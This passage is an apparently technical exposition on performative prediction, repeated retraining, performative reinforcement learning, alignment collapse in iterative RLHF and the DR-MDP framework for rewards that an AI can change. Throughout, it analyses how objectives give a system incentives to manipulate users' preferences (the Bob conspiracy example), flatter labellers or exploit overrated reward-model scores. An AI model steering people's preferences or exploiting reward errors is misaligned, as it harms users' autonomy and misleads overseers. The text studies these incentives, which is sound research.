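- **Too much sensitivity.** Suppose the outcome is $y=1+\varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $(y-\theta)^2$, for which $m=L$. Retraining gives $\theta_{t+1}=1+\varepsilon\theta_t$. Starting from 0 with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the models are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With $\varepsilon=2$ they are 1, 3, 7 and so on without limit, even though a stable model exists at −1. With $\varepsilon=1$ there is no stable model.
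- **No strong convexity.** Let $y=\varepsilon\theta$, with loss $Ly\theta$ and $\theta$ between −1 and 1. Any positive $\theta$ makes $y$ positive, so retraining picks −1, and the next round picks 1. The models alternate forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is.
- **No smoothness.** A strongly convex loss with a sharp corner can make retraining jump between 2 and $-1/(2\varepsilon)$, again for any positive $\varepsilon$.

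These examples show that no weaker condition of this kind would work for every problem, but retraining can still converge on a particular problem that violates the condition. In a simulation with 18,357 credit records, borrowers changed three of their ten features to get a better score. Retraining converged for small values of $\varepsilon$, even though the theorem's condition held only at $\varepsilon=0.01$, and diverged for large ones. Taking one gradient step per round instead of fully retraining also converged for small values, although none of them met the corresponding theorem's condition.

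The guarantee is much weaker with finite data. The theorem requires on the order of $(1/\varepsilon\delta)^k$ samples per round to come within $\delta$ of the stable model, where $k$ is the dimension of each data point. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and $k=10$, that is about $10^{13}$ samples.

### Why a stable model need not be the best one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)X$, so predictions are partly self-fulfilling. The stable and optimal models are

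$$\theta_{PS}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{PO}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Let $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$ and $X=1$. The stable model predicts 75% heads, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its expected squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.1875, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the gap between 83% and 77% adds.

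If the loss is strongly convex and changes at most $L_z$ times as fast as the data, every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/m$ of every optimal one. But finding an optimal model is harder than finding a stable one, because the performative risk can be non-convex even when $\varepsilon<m/L$.

Optimality is also harder to check than stability. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can test whether a model is stable by deploying it and retraining once. To show that the model is optimal, the developer must know how every other model would have performed on the data its own deployment would have produced.

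### One preference, three policies

Suppose a chatbot can give Nadia response A or response B, and she comes to like A more when she sees it more often. Her reward for A equals $p$, the probability that the policy shows A, and her reward for B is always 0. The reference policy shows each response half the time, and $\beta=1$. If the reward for A were fixed at $r$, the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective would show A with probability $\sigma(r)$, by the exponential formula.

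Suppose a developer measures a user's reward for A under the reference policy, finds $r=0.5$, and deploys a policy that chooses A with probability $p=\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$. Deployment changes the user's reward for A to 0.62, so the developer retrains and gets $p\approx0.651$. Further retraining gives 0.657 and eventually settles at the performatively stable policy $p\approx0.659$, where $p=\sigma(p)$.

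A developer who counts the policy's effect on her taste maximizes

$$p\cdot p-\Big[p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)+\log2\Big],$$

where the bracket is the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p=\sigma(2p)$, or about 0.84. The extra $p$ inside the logistic function is the benefit from making A more valuable to her.

The theorem explains why retraining settles quickly here. With $p$ as the parameter and Nadia's reward as the data, $\varepsilon=1$. The KL penalty has a second derivative of at least 4, so $m=4$. The proof uses smoothness only in the data, for which $L=1$. Each round therefore shrinks the distance to the stable policy by a factor of at least 4.

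Which policy should Nadia want? The table scores each one, including the KL penalty, by three different tastes.

| Policy | Probability of A | By her starting taste (A worth 0.5) | By the taste the policy produces | By the taste the last policy produces (A worth 0.84) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.422 |
| Reward fixed at its starting value | 0.62 | 0.281 | 0.357 | 0.495 |
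| Repeated retraining | 0.66 | 0.278 | 0.383 | 0.505 |
| Influence counted | 0.84 | 0.162 | 0.452 | 0.452 |

The performatively optimal policy, which puts probability 0.84 on A, is worse by Nadia's starting taste than leaving the chatbot unchanged. It also puts too much probability on A by the taste it leaves her with, under which the best probability would be about 0.70. The policy comes out best only if each policy is scored by a different taste and a point under one taste is treated as equal to a point under another.

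The answer also depends on whether the KL penalty represents something she cares about, such as variety or the quality of the text. If it doesn't, she should want A every time, since A is worth more than B under all of these tastes. If it does, there is a good case for 0.62 or 0.66, which score almost equally under her starting taste. But we can't use the convergence theorem to decide which taste should count, because that is a normative question.

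Her votes can't determine the performatively optimal policy either, though they do determine the stable one. Suppose seeing A spoils B for her instead of making her like A more, so that A is always worth 0 and B is worth $-p$. The difference between the rewards is still $p$, so she votes exactly as before and retraining still settles at 0.66. Optimizing with the policy's influence included, however, now means maximizing $-p(1-p)$ minus the penalty, which gives 0.50.

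### When the policy also changes what happens next

In reinforcement learning, a deployed policy can change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) write the resulting environment as $M(\pi)$, with rewards $r_\pi$ and transition probabilities $P_\pi$. The definitions of stable and optimal still apply, with $M(\pi)$ in place of $\mathcal D(\theta)$.

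Their example has one state and two actions. If the policy takes action $a$ with probability $q$, then $a$ earns $\tfrac12-\varepsilon q$ and $b$ earns $\tfrac12+\varepsilon q$. Always taking $b$ is stable and earns $\tfrac12$ per step. Taking $a$ a quarter of the time earns an average of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$, because occasionally taking the worse action raises the reward for $b$. This policy isn't stable, because the learner would do better in the resulting environment by always taking $b$.

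Retraining needs a new proof here because a change in $P_\pi$ changes which patterns of visits to states are possible. Mandal and colleagues work with the occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. They assume that rewards change at most $\varepsilon_r$ times as fast as $d$, and transition probabilities at most $\varepsilon_p$ times as fast. They also subtract $\frac\lambda2\|d\|^2$ from the objective to make it strongly curved. Repeated retraining then converges to a stable solution of this modified problem if

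$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states.

This requirement is very strict. With ten states, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon_r=0.01$ and no change in the transitions, $\lambda$ must exceed about 76,000. If there are two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a $\lambda$ this large means the rewards can move $d$ by a distance of less than 0.0001, even though the entries of $d$ add up to 10. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence to a policy that almost ignores the reward.

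The bound also grows with the number of states, which makes it impractical for text. Mandal and Radanovic (2025) extended the approach to linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features of states and actions. According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026), these results still need strong assumptions about sensitivity.

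People may also respond gradually. Mandal credits Rank and colleagues (2024) with a version in which the environment adjusts over several deployments. In Nadia's example, suppose her reward for A moves only a tenth of the way towards $p$ in each round. The stable policy is still 0.66, but retraining after the first deployment moves the policy only from 0.622 to 0.625. A developer who checked then might conclude that the policy was stable, although it would eventually move more than ten times that distance.

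Other algorithms, proposed in 2025 by Chen and Huang and by Basu and colleagues, aim for the performative optimum by adjusting the policy in gradient steps. Mandal explains that their guarantees need further conditions, such as a regularizer strong enough to dominate or a particular way of parametrizing the policy.

### Mixtures that are stable without a limit on sensitivity

If small changes in the model can cause large changes in the data, there may be no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Retraining with squared loss then makes the model's prediction alternate between 0 and 1.

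Farina and Perdomo (2026), whose result Mandal builds on, avoid this by choosing a model at random for each deployment. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture produced. In the example, a developer could deploy 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. The outcomes would then be 0 and 1 equally often. The best single prediction would be 0.5, and its loss on those outcomes would be only 0.0005 lower than the mixture's.

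Online learning gives a general way to find such mixtures. Let $\ell_t(\theta)$ be the loss of $\theta$ on the data that the model deployed in round $t$ produced. An algorithm with low static regret satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(\theta_t)-\min_\theta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(\theta)\le\frac{\text{Reg}(T)}T.$$

The left-hand side measures how far an equal mixture of the deployed models is from being stable. Static regret is a suitable measure here because neither it nor stability accounts for how a different model would have changed the data. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures approach stability at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ without any assumption about sensitivity.

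Mandal shows that this works only partly in reinforcement learning. A mixture is globally stable if no alternative policy would earn more on average in the environments the mixture produces. Local stability is a weaker condition that sums the advantage of changing the action in each state, weighted by how often the deployed policy, rather than the alternative, visits that state.

A two-stage example shows the difference between local and global stability. At each stage one action is safe and the other ends in failure, and the same action is safe at both stages. The environment picks whichever safe action makes the deployed policy less likely to survive. A policy that chooses almost at random survives about a quarter of the time, and mixing policies tilted very slightly toward each action can make each environment occur half the time. A policy that always takes action 1 at one stage and still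 chooses at random at the other survives half the time in one environment and never in the other. That averages a quarter, so changing one stage gains nothing and the mixture is almost exactly locally stable. But a policy that takes action 1 at both stages survives every time in one environment and never in the other, which averages one half, so the mixture is far from globally stable.

Local stability needs no assumption about how the environment responds. Mandal's algorithm raises the probability of each action exponentially in its value, weighted by how often the policy visits the state. After $T$ deployments with $A$ actions, the local gap is at most

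$$\frac1{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}}.$$

With ten states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, no policy can earn more than 10, and the bound is 1.9 after 10,000 deployments. It falls below 0.1 after about 3.5 million.

For global stability, Mandal assumes that all transition probabilities lie within $\varepsilon_P$ of one reference environment. The bound has a term of $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$ that doesn't shrink with more deployments. With $\gamma=0.9$, this term is below the maximum possible value of 10 only if $\varepsilon_P$ is below about 0.011.

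Some gap is unavoidable, but its minimum size is less certain. In the survival example, the gap is at least of order $\gamma^2\varepsilon_P^2/(1-\gamma)$ for any mixture, however much data the learner has. The larger lower bound, $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(8(1-\gamma))$, applies only to a learner that has seen at most $K/(24\varepsilon_P^2)$ trajectories, where $K$ is the number of actions. For 20 actions and $\varepsilon_P=0.1$, that limit is 83 trajectories.

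The floor comes only from changes in the transitions, and Mandal does not limit how the rewards can change. If a chatbot gives single replies and changes only how Nadia scores them, the floor is zero. For two responses with rewards between 0 and 1, the global gap is at most about 0.06 after 100 deployments.

### Checking the conditions for RLHF

Whether the loss is strongly convex depends on which quantities are treated as its parameters. The KL-regularized loss is strongly convex in the response probabilities, as Nadia's example shows, but not in the weights of the neural network that produces them. The Bradley-Terry loss for a linear reward model is convex, but strongly convex only if the compared features vary in every direction or the developer adds a regularizer. Perdomo and colleagues added a regularizer to the logistic loss in their simulation for this reason.

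The KL penalty also determines how strongly the policy can influence Nadia's reward before the guarantee fails. If her reward for A is $kp$, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable policy by at most $k/(4\beta)$, and the guarantee requires this factor to be below 1. With $\beta=0.1$, it therefore covers only $k<0.4$, so moving from never showing A to always showing it must change her reward for A by less than 0.4 points.

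Above the limit, the outcome can depend on where the chatbot starts. Suppose her reward for each response equals the probability that she sees it, so that A's advantage is $2p-1$, and let $\beta=0.25$. A chatbot that first shows A 51% of the time ends up showing it 98% of the time, while one that starts at 49% ends at 2%. If she instead tires of whatever she sees more, so that A's advantage is $1-2p$, retraining eventually alternates between showing A 98% and 2% of the time. The even split is then both stable and optimal, but retraining moves away from it.

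The sensitivity of real people's preferences to a chatbot's policy, $\varepsilon$, is the hardest number to supply. None of these theorems estimates it, and a log from one deployed policy isn't enough to estimate it. A developer could randomly assign users to two policies and later ask both groups the same comparisons. The difference in their answers, divided by the difference between the policies, would be a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ for the preferences that the comparisons measure. Using network weights to measure the difference between the policies would be of little use, since a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the text.

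Perdomo and colleagues make a more basic assumption that the distribution map stays fixed, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as an environment that reacts to each model as if it were the first. People who remember earlier models violate this assumption. If Nadia used a wordy chatbot for a year before the terse one, her votes on the terse one may differ from those of someone who started with it. In that case, the terse chatbot has no single $\mathcal D(\theta)$. A cultural trend towards shorter answers would also violate the assumption, even though the chatbot didn't cause it.

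If the influence of earlier models fades, retraining may still settle on a stable policy, as in the gradual version of Nadia's example. But if the first chatbot permanently fixes her taste, each history may lead to a different stable policy. Mandal notes that Brown and colleagues, and Izzo and colleagues, have extended performative prediction to responses that depend on the whole sequence of models.

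Memory is a particular problem for mixtures of policies. Mandal assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn for the current episode, not to the mixture as a whole. If a chatbot switched between policies from day to day, Nadia would probably respond to her overall experience of it, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

### Alignment collapse when only the reward model moves

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies the feedback loop of online RLHF, in which the developer keeps retraining the reward model on labels for the policy's own responses. The policy and the reward model change while human preferences stay fixed, much as in Munos and colleagues' theorem that a misspecified reward depends on which policy generated the answers.

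They treat the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model's parameters $\varphi^*(\theta)$ are the follower's best fit to labels on the policy's responses. If $J(\theta,\varphi)$ is the KL-regularized objective, its total derivative is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\varphi^*(\theta)\big)=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi}\,\frac{d\varphi^*}{d\theta}.$$

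Standard RLHF uses only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the parameter-steering term. It gives each response a bonus equal to how much training the reward model on more such responses would change its average score for the policy. Without this term, training can lead to what they call "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses fails to correct the errors or even reinforces them.

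Computing the exact bonus is impractical for a large model, so their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), approximates it. Suppose the reward model gives a response the score $r$, its true value is $U$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(r-U)^2$. One gradient step on that response changes its score in proportion to

$$-(r-U)\,\|\nabla_\varphi r\|^2.$$

FPO adds a multiple of this expression to the score. The added term penalizes overrated responses, whose scores retraining would lower, and favours underrated ones. Since $U$ is normally unknown, a second version, lookahead, estimates the correction from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update.

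The approximation is easier to defend than the exact term because it includes only a response's effect on its own score, while the exact bonus can also favour responses that cause the reward model to overrate the policy's other output. Even the corrective effect depends on the policy being unable to change the labels. If the policy could change what people want, counting that influence would reward it for doing so. In Nadia's example, counting that influence raises the probability of A from 0.66 to 0.84.

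In a small simulation, responses were points in ten dimensions and the true value peaked at one of them. With a reward model of two 32-unit layers, the standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely removed the drift, as did training the reward model on its full history of data. This is expected because a reward model that fits the true values exactly has no errors for further training to correct, so the steering term vanishes (ignoring regularization).

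The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption at 81 points during training in the small simulation, and it was false at every one.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. In each round the policy generated eight responses of at most 32 tokens, and the developer's program trained it on the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B replaced the human labellers and favoured text to which it assigned high probability. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

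| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FPO with true preferences, against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is higher than a developer could expect. That version used the simulated labeller's true preferences to choose among the eight candidates, which standard RLHF did not do, so some of its advantage may come from better information. Lookahead FPO is the fairer test, but its advantage comes from a single training run for each method and has a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.06 in a two-sided test).

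The simulated labeller used in training rewarded probable text, while the judge used in the evaluation rewarded truthful answers, so the win rates don't directly show that standard RLHF had collapsed by the labeller's standard. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests that the differences on TruthfulQA didn't come from a general loss of ability.

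## Rewards that change and can be influenced, and whether a larger state restores a fixed reward

A developer can use the theory of retraining to work out where a policy will settle, but not to decide which of Nadia's tastes to judge the result by. Carroll and colleagues built the DR-MDP so that nobody can compute a best policy without making that decision.

### One person, several judges

A DR-MDP has states $s$, actions $a$, a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, a reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ for each $\theta$, and a transition law

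$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

The AI's action can therefore change the person's $\theta$ as well as the world, whereas $\theta$ is fixed in a standard assistance game. Any $\theta$ also assigns a reward to every step, including steps at which the person has a different $\theta$, so the model can represent what Nadia thinks today about a future in which someone has manipulated her into being happy.

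A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximizes the expected total of $R_\theta$ over the $H$ steps, using the same $\theta$ to evaluate every step. If one policy is optimal for every $\theta$ the person could reach, it is the natural choice. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the DR-MDP normatively ambiguous.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

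| Judge | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even when he would believe it, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

One way to choose is to let the Bob of each moment judge that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

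$$U_{RT}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

If Bob starts out natural, the first act of influence scores −100 and each later one scores 100, for a total of $100H-200$ over $H$ steps. Doing nothing scores $10H$. Doing nothing therefore scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influence scores higher over three (100 to 30) and over every longer horizon.

This result depends on treating a point from one Bob as equal to a point from the other. If influenced Bob's scores were 10 and −10 instead of 100 and −100, neither Bob's preferred policy would change, but influence would score $10H-110$, which is always less than $10H$.

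A defender of real-time reward might answer that if natural Bob objects so strongly, he should report a more negative score. Over 365 steps, he would have to score the first act of influence below −32,750 to prevent it. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this kind of strategic voting has no natural end.

Maximizing real-time reward can lead a system to influence a person who prefers inaction both before and after the change. In another of their examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the change, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 after it. The best policy for real-time reward still influences the person at every step but the last, because both actions score higher after the change. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect what the earlier and later selves both want, though one could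 argue that moving someone to a more contented state is a benefit.

### Whose preferences current methods serve

When developers decide who gives feedback and when, they choose which $\theta$ to use for evaluation, even if they never mention $\theta$. A recommender system that learns from clicks uses each user's evaluation at the time of the click, so its objective resembles real-time reward.

In RLHF, the incentive to influence labellers depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, labellers judge a response after reading all of it, so they use their final $\theta$ to judge every token, including any that changed their minds. This gives the model an incentive to flatter labellers or sound authoritative. If each step is a whole turn of a conversation, standard RLHF is closer to a myopic objective, because it maximizes the reward of the next reply without accounting for its effect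 on later turns.

A reward model that developers train once and then optimize over long conversations resembles initial reward, which evaluates everything using the person's first $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers record his preferences. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would later have questioned them. Inverse reinforcement learning also fits initial reward if giving demonstrations doesn't change the demonstrator.

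These correspondences are approximate. They require the recorded state to reveal the person's $\theta$, people with the same $\theta$ to change in the same way, and the training data to cover the situations that the system will meet. In most RLHF, the labeller isn't the user, so training directly rewards influence over the labeller. If the requirements fail, the learned reward mixes evaluations by different people in different states of mind. This mixture may be one fixed function, but it needn't match what any person wanted at any time.

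### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the reward function used to evaluate a policy. The third column of the table gives the best policy for Bob if he starts out natural and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Who judges step $t$ | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at step $t$ | Influence | It pays to turn people into someone who gives higher scores |
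| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Earlier selves have no say, so any change that ends in approval can pay |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | It can lock in old preferences or leave the later person very dissatisfied |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would be at step $t$ without the AI | Do nothing | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that course, and can still reward influence |
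| Constrained real-time reward | The person at step $t$, with influence on $\theta$ forbidden | Do nothing | It may permit little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at step $t$, with later steps ignored | Do nothing | It ignores delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Someone has to choose $\theta^*$, and pursuing it can move the person away from it |
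| ParetoUD | Every reachable $\theta$ | Do nothing | It often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive towards influence. Maximizing it means showing Bob conspiracies even if there is only one step, because Bob scores that step at 100 after being shown conspiracies and at 10 after inaction.

Optimizing the initial reward looks safe for Bob only because he starts in the natural state. If he is already a believer when the developers measure his preferences, the best policy keeps him one, and steers him back if he recovers by chance. Measuring his preferences again wouldn't necessarily help, since he would still prefer that policy.

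Ignoring changes in $\theta$ doesn't remove the incentive to cause them either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system optimizing his initial $\theta$ would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every step at −10. Optimizing natural shifts reward or myopic reward would also lead the system to push him into poetry.

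ParetoUD avoids choosing a judge. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if every reachable $\theta$ rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\ge\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta.$$

Among these policies, ParetoUD picks one that no other policy beats under one $\theta$ without doing worse under another. It never has to compare one self's scores with another's. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better but agree that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

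The rule is much stricter than asking people afterwards whether they are glad of a change, since Bob would say yes after being influenced. It also needs a meaningful baseline in which the system does nothing. A recommender system has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the baseline can be difficult.

### How the horizon affects influence

Bob's example suggests that a shorter horizon would reduce the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for real-time reward under these conditions:

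- The problem is finite and its transitions are deterministic.
- The person has exactly two possible values of $\theta$.
- The change happens only if the system takes a particular action in a state that it can reach.
- The change is permanent.

Let $\bar r_1$ be the long-run average reward per step that some policy earns after the change, and $\bar r_0$ the best long-run average without it. If $\bar r_1 > \bar r_0$, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

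The proof compares a fixed cost with a growing gain. Reaching the change takes a fixed number of steps and loses at most a fixed number of points, while the advantage afterwards grows in proportion to the horizon. Bob's numbers follow the same pattern. The first act of influence costs 110 points relative to doing nothing and each later step gains 90, so influence pays from the third step. (His example falls outside the theorem because doing nothing changes him back.)

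The theorem doesn't imply that short horizons are safe. Clickbait can be the best choice for a system that looks only one step ahead, because the loss of trust comes later. In that case, a longer horizon removes the incentive. In another constructed example, influence yields −10 points in each of the first two steps, then 9 points, falling by 1 each step, while inaction yields 1 point per step. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. The theorem's condition fails here because the benefit of influence keeps shrinking.

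A platform may also face several kinds of influence at once. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon could let a system learn to addict its users.

Developers may not know their system's effective horizon either. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers keep retraining the predictions on the results. This procedure is a form of policy improvement, even though each choice looks myopic. With accurate enough predictions, it converges to the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session.

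### The case for a larger state

A mathematician might object that none of this requires a new kind of decision problem. The argument has three premises:

1. If a person evaluates the same action differently at two times, some fact explains the difference, such as the date, their mood or what they have seen.
2. The developer can add that fact to the state. With $\dot s=(s,\theta)$ and $R(\dot s,a)=R_\theta(s,a)$, a single function $R$ gives every evaluation and never changes.
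3. The theory of fixed rewards applies whatever the states contain.

It would follow that assuming a fixed reward costs nothing except a longer description of the state.

Much of this is right, including the construction itself, and Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $U(\xi)$ be any rule that assigns a total score to a trajectory $\xi$, the full record of states, actions and values of $\theta$. The construction includes the history so far in the state and gives zero reward until the last step, when the reward is $U(\xi)$. A policy is optimal in this ordinary decision process exactly when it is optimal for $U$ in the DR-MDP. So a problem with a changing reward can still be well defined and have an optimal policy.

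If the enlarged state records Bob's whole history, two actions at each of 30 steps give $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible histories. But many objectives need far less memory, and real-time reward needs only his current $\theta$.

The argument for a larger state works best when the chatbot doesn't cause the change in reward. If Nadia wants longer answers in winter whatever the chatbot does, a reward that takes the date as an input describes her well. Adding the date to the state gives the chatbot no reason to change what she wants, because the chatbot can't change the date. Son and colleagues' time-dependent reward also takes time as an input.

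*Reward function learning*, a LessWrong post about agents that learn their reward function while acting, calls a learning process unriggable if, roughly, the agent's actions can't shift the reward function it should expect to learn. The agent's value function is then the same as for a single ordinary reward function. Such an agent also never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse by every candidate reward function, whereas an agent that maximizes real-time reward does so when it overrides two selves who agree.

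### The enlarged reward must name a judge

The premise that the developer can define $R(\dot s,a)$ leaves open which definition to use when the AI can change $\theta$. One option is to set it to $R_\theta(s,a)$ for the current $\theta$, which evaluates each moment by the person's reward function at that moment. This is real-time reward, the objective that leads the system to influence Bob. Other definitions are just as fixed. The table defines Bob's enlarged reward in three ways.

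| Bob's state | Action | Judged by the Bob of that moment | Judged by natural Bob | Judged by influenced Bob |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural | Do nothing | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| Natural | Show conspiracies | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Influenced | Do nothing | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | Show conspiracies | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| **Best policy, horizon above two** | | **Influence** | **Do nothing** | **Influence** |

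Each column is a fixed function of the same enlarged state, and standard algorithms can optimize any of them. The rewriting turns an objective into a fixed reward, but the developer has to choose the objective first.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the choice can't be derived from the numbers alone. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. The states, actions, transitions and rewards match Bob's exactly, so any general rule that uses only these has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

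The description leaves out information, such as the difference between exercise and misinformation, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this omission. But adding a label for the content doesn't determine how to use that label. Someone still has to decide that becoming energized gives Diana more authority and that becoming a conspiracy theorist gives Bob less. Nobody can make that judgment case by case in a product with millions of kinds of content.

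### The added state is hidden and costly to learn

A policy can use $\theta$ only if the system can observe or infer it. Most preference datasets record the prompt, the responses and the vote, but not the labeller's state of mind. A reward model fitted without $\theta$ estimates an average over the labellers.

Suppose that 10% of a platform's users are like influenced Bob and the rest are like natural Bob. Showing conspiracies then has an average score of −80, and doing nothing has an average of −1. If 60% are like influenced Bob, the averages become 20 and −56. The reward over the enlarged state is the same in both cases, but the function that the developer can fit scores doing nothing higher in the first case and showing conspiracies higher in the second. If the platform's own policy caused the shift, each round of retraining will fit preferences that earlier rounds produced.

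Recording more about people helps, but it adds quantities to estimate. Suppose a developer gives the 4,096-feature reward model a separate set of weights for each month. A year then requires 49,152 weights instead of 4,096. Since Zhu and colleagues' bound on the squared error grows in proportion to the number of weights, matching the old accuracy takes about twelve times as many comparisons. The developer also has no labels for next month yet, and so must assume something about how the weights change, as drift models do explicitly.

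If the state includes the whole history, no state occurs twice, so for any record there is a reward function that fits it perfectly but predicts nothing. The same is true of Shehab and colleagues' unrestricted time-varying rewards. The larger state is informative only if we restrict how the reward can depend on it, and those restrictions can be false.

Labels that people give in the moment also leave part of the table empty. They show what Bob thinks of conspiracies while he is influenced, but not what natural Bob thinks of showing them to his influenced self. A developer who wants natural Bob to be the judge has to ask him about that situation in advance.

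Carroll and colleagues outline how a researcher might learn all the reward functions from a large and varied group of people. The researcher would fit one reward function to the people in each cognitive state, and use records of other people to estimate how these states change. This requires that the researcher can observe each person's cognitive state and that people in the same state want the same things. The method would provide the scores and transitions in Bob's problem, but not the choice of judge.

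### Stable tastes beneath changing behaviour

The economists Stigler and Becker make a more ambitious version of the larger-state argument in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. In their account, the change is in a stock of skill and experience, which they call consumption capital.

Their main example is music. A person's utility is $U(M,Z)$, where $M$ is the appreciation they get from music and $Z$ is everything else they enjoy. Appreciation depends on listening time and on musical capital, which grows with past appreciation. Someone who listens more each year still has the same tastes, because $U$ hasn't changed. They listen more because their greater musical capital lets them get more appreciation from each hour.

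Heroin works in reverse, because past euphoria reduces the capital that produces future euphoria. If one dose used to give 10 units of euphoria and now gives 5, a user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 needs 1.6 doses instead of one. Heroin use rises by 60% while euphoria falls. In this account, use grows because demand for euphoria is insensitive to its cost.

In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) extends the idea with a stock of personal capital, which comes from a person's own past, and a stock of social capital, which comes from the influence of others. He applies them to advertising and peer pressure, which are much closer to the influence an AI system might have.

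This theory avoids one problem of the plain rewriting because it specifies what evaluates every moment, namely the unchanging $U$. Anything that appears to be a new preference is a new way of producing the same satisfactions. Applied to Bob, the theory would treat his liking for conspiracies as capital. Showing them to him is then an investment that loses 110 points in the first step and gains 90 in each later one, so the system should show them, as it should under real-time reward. The calculation leaves out natural Bob's view that he shouldn't watch them even if he came to enjoy them, unless that view is treated as a mistaken forecast.

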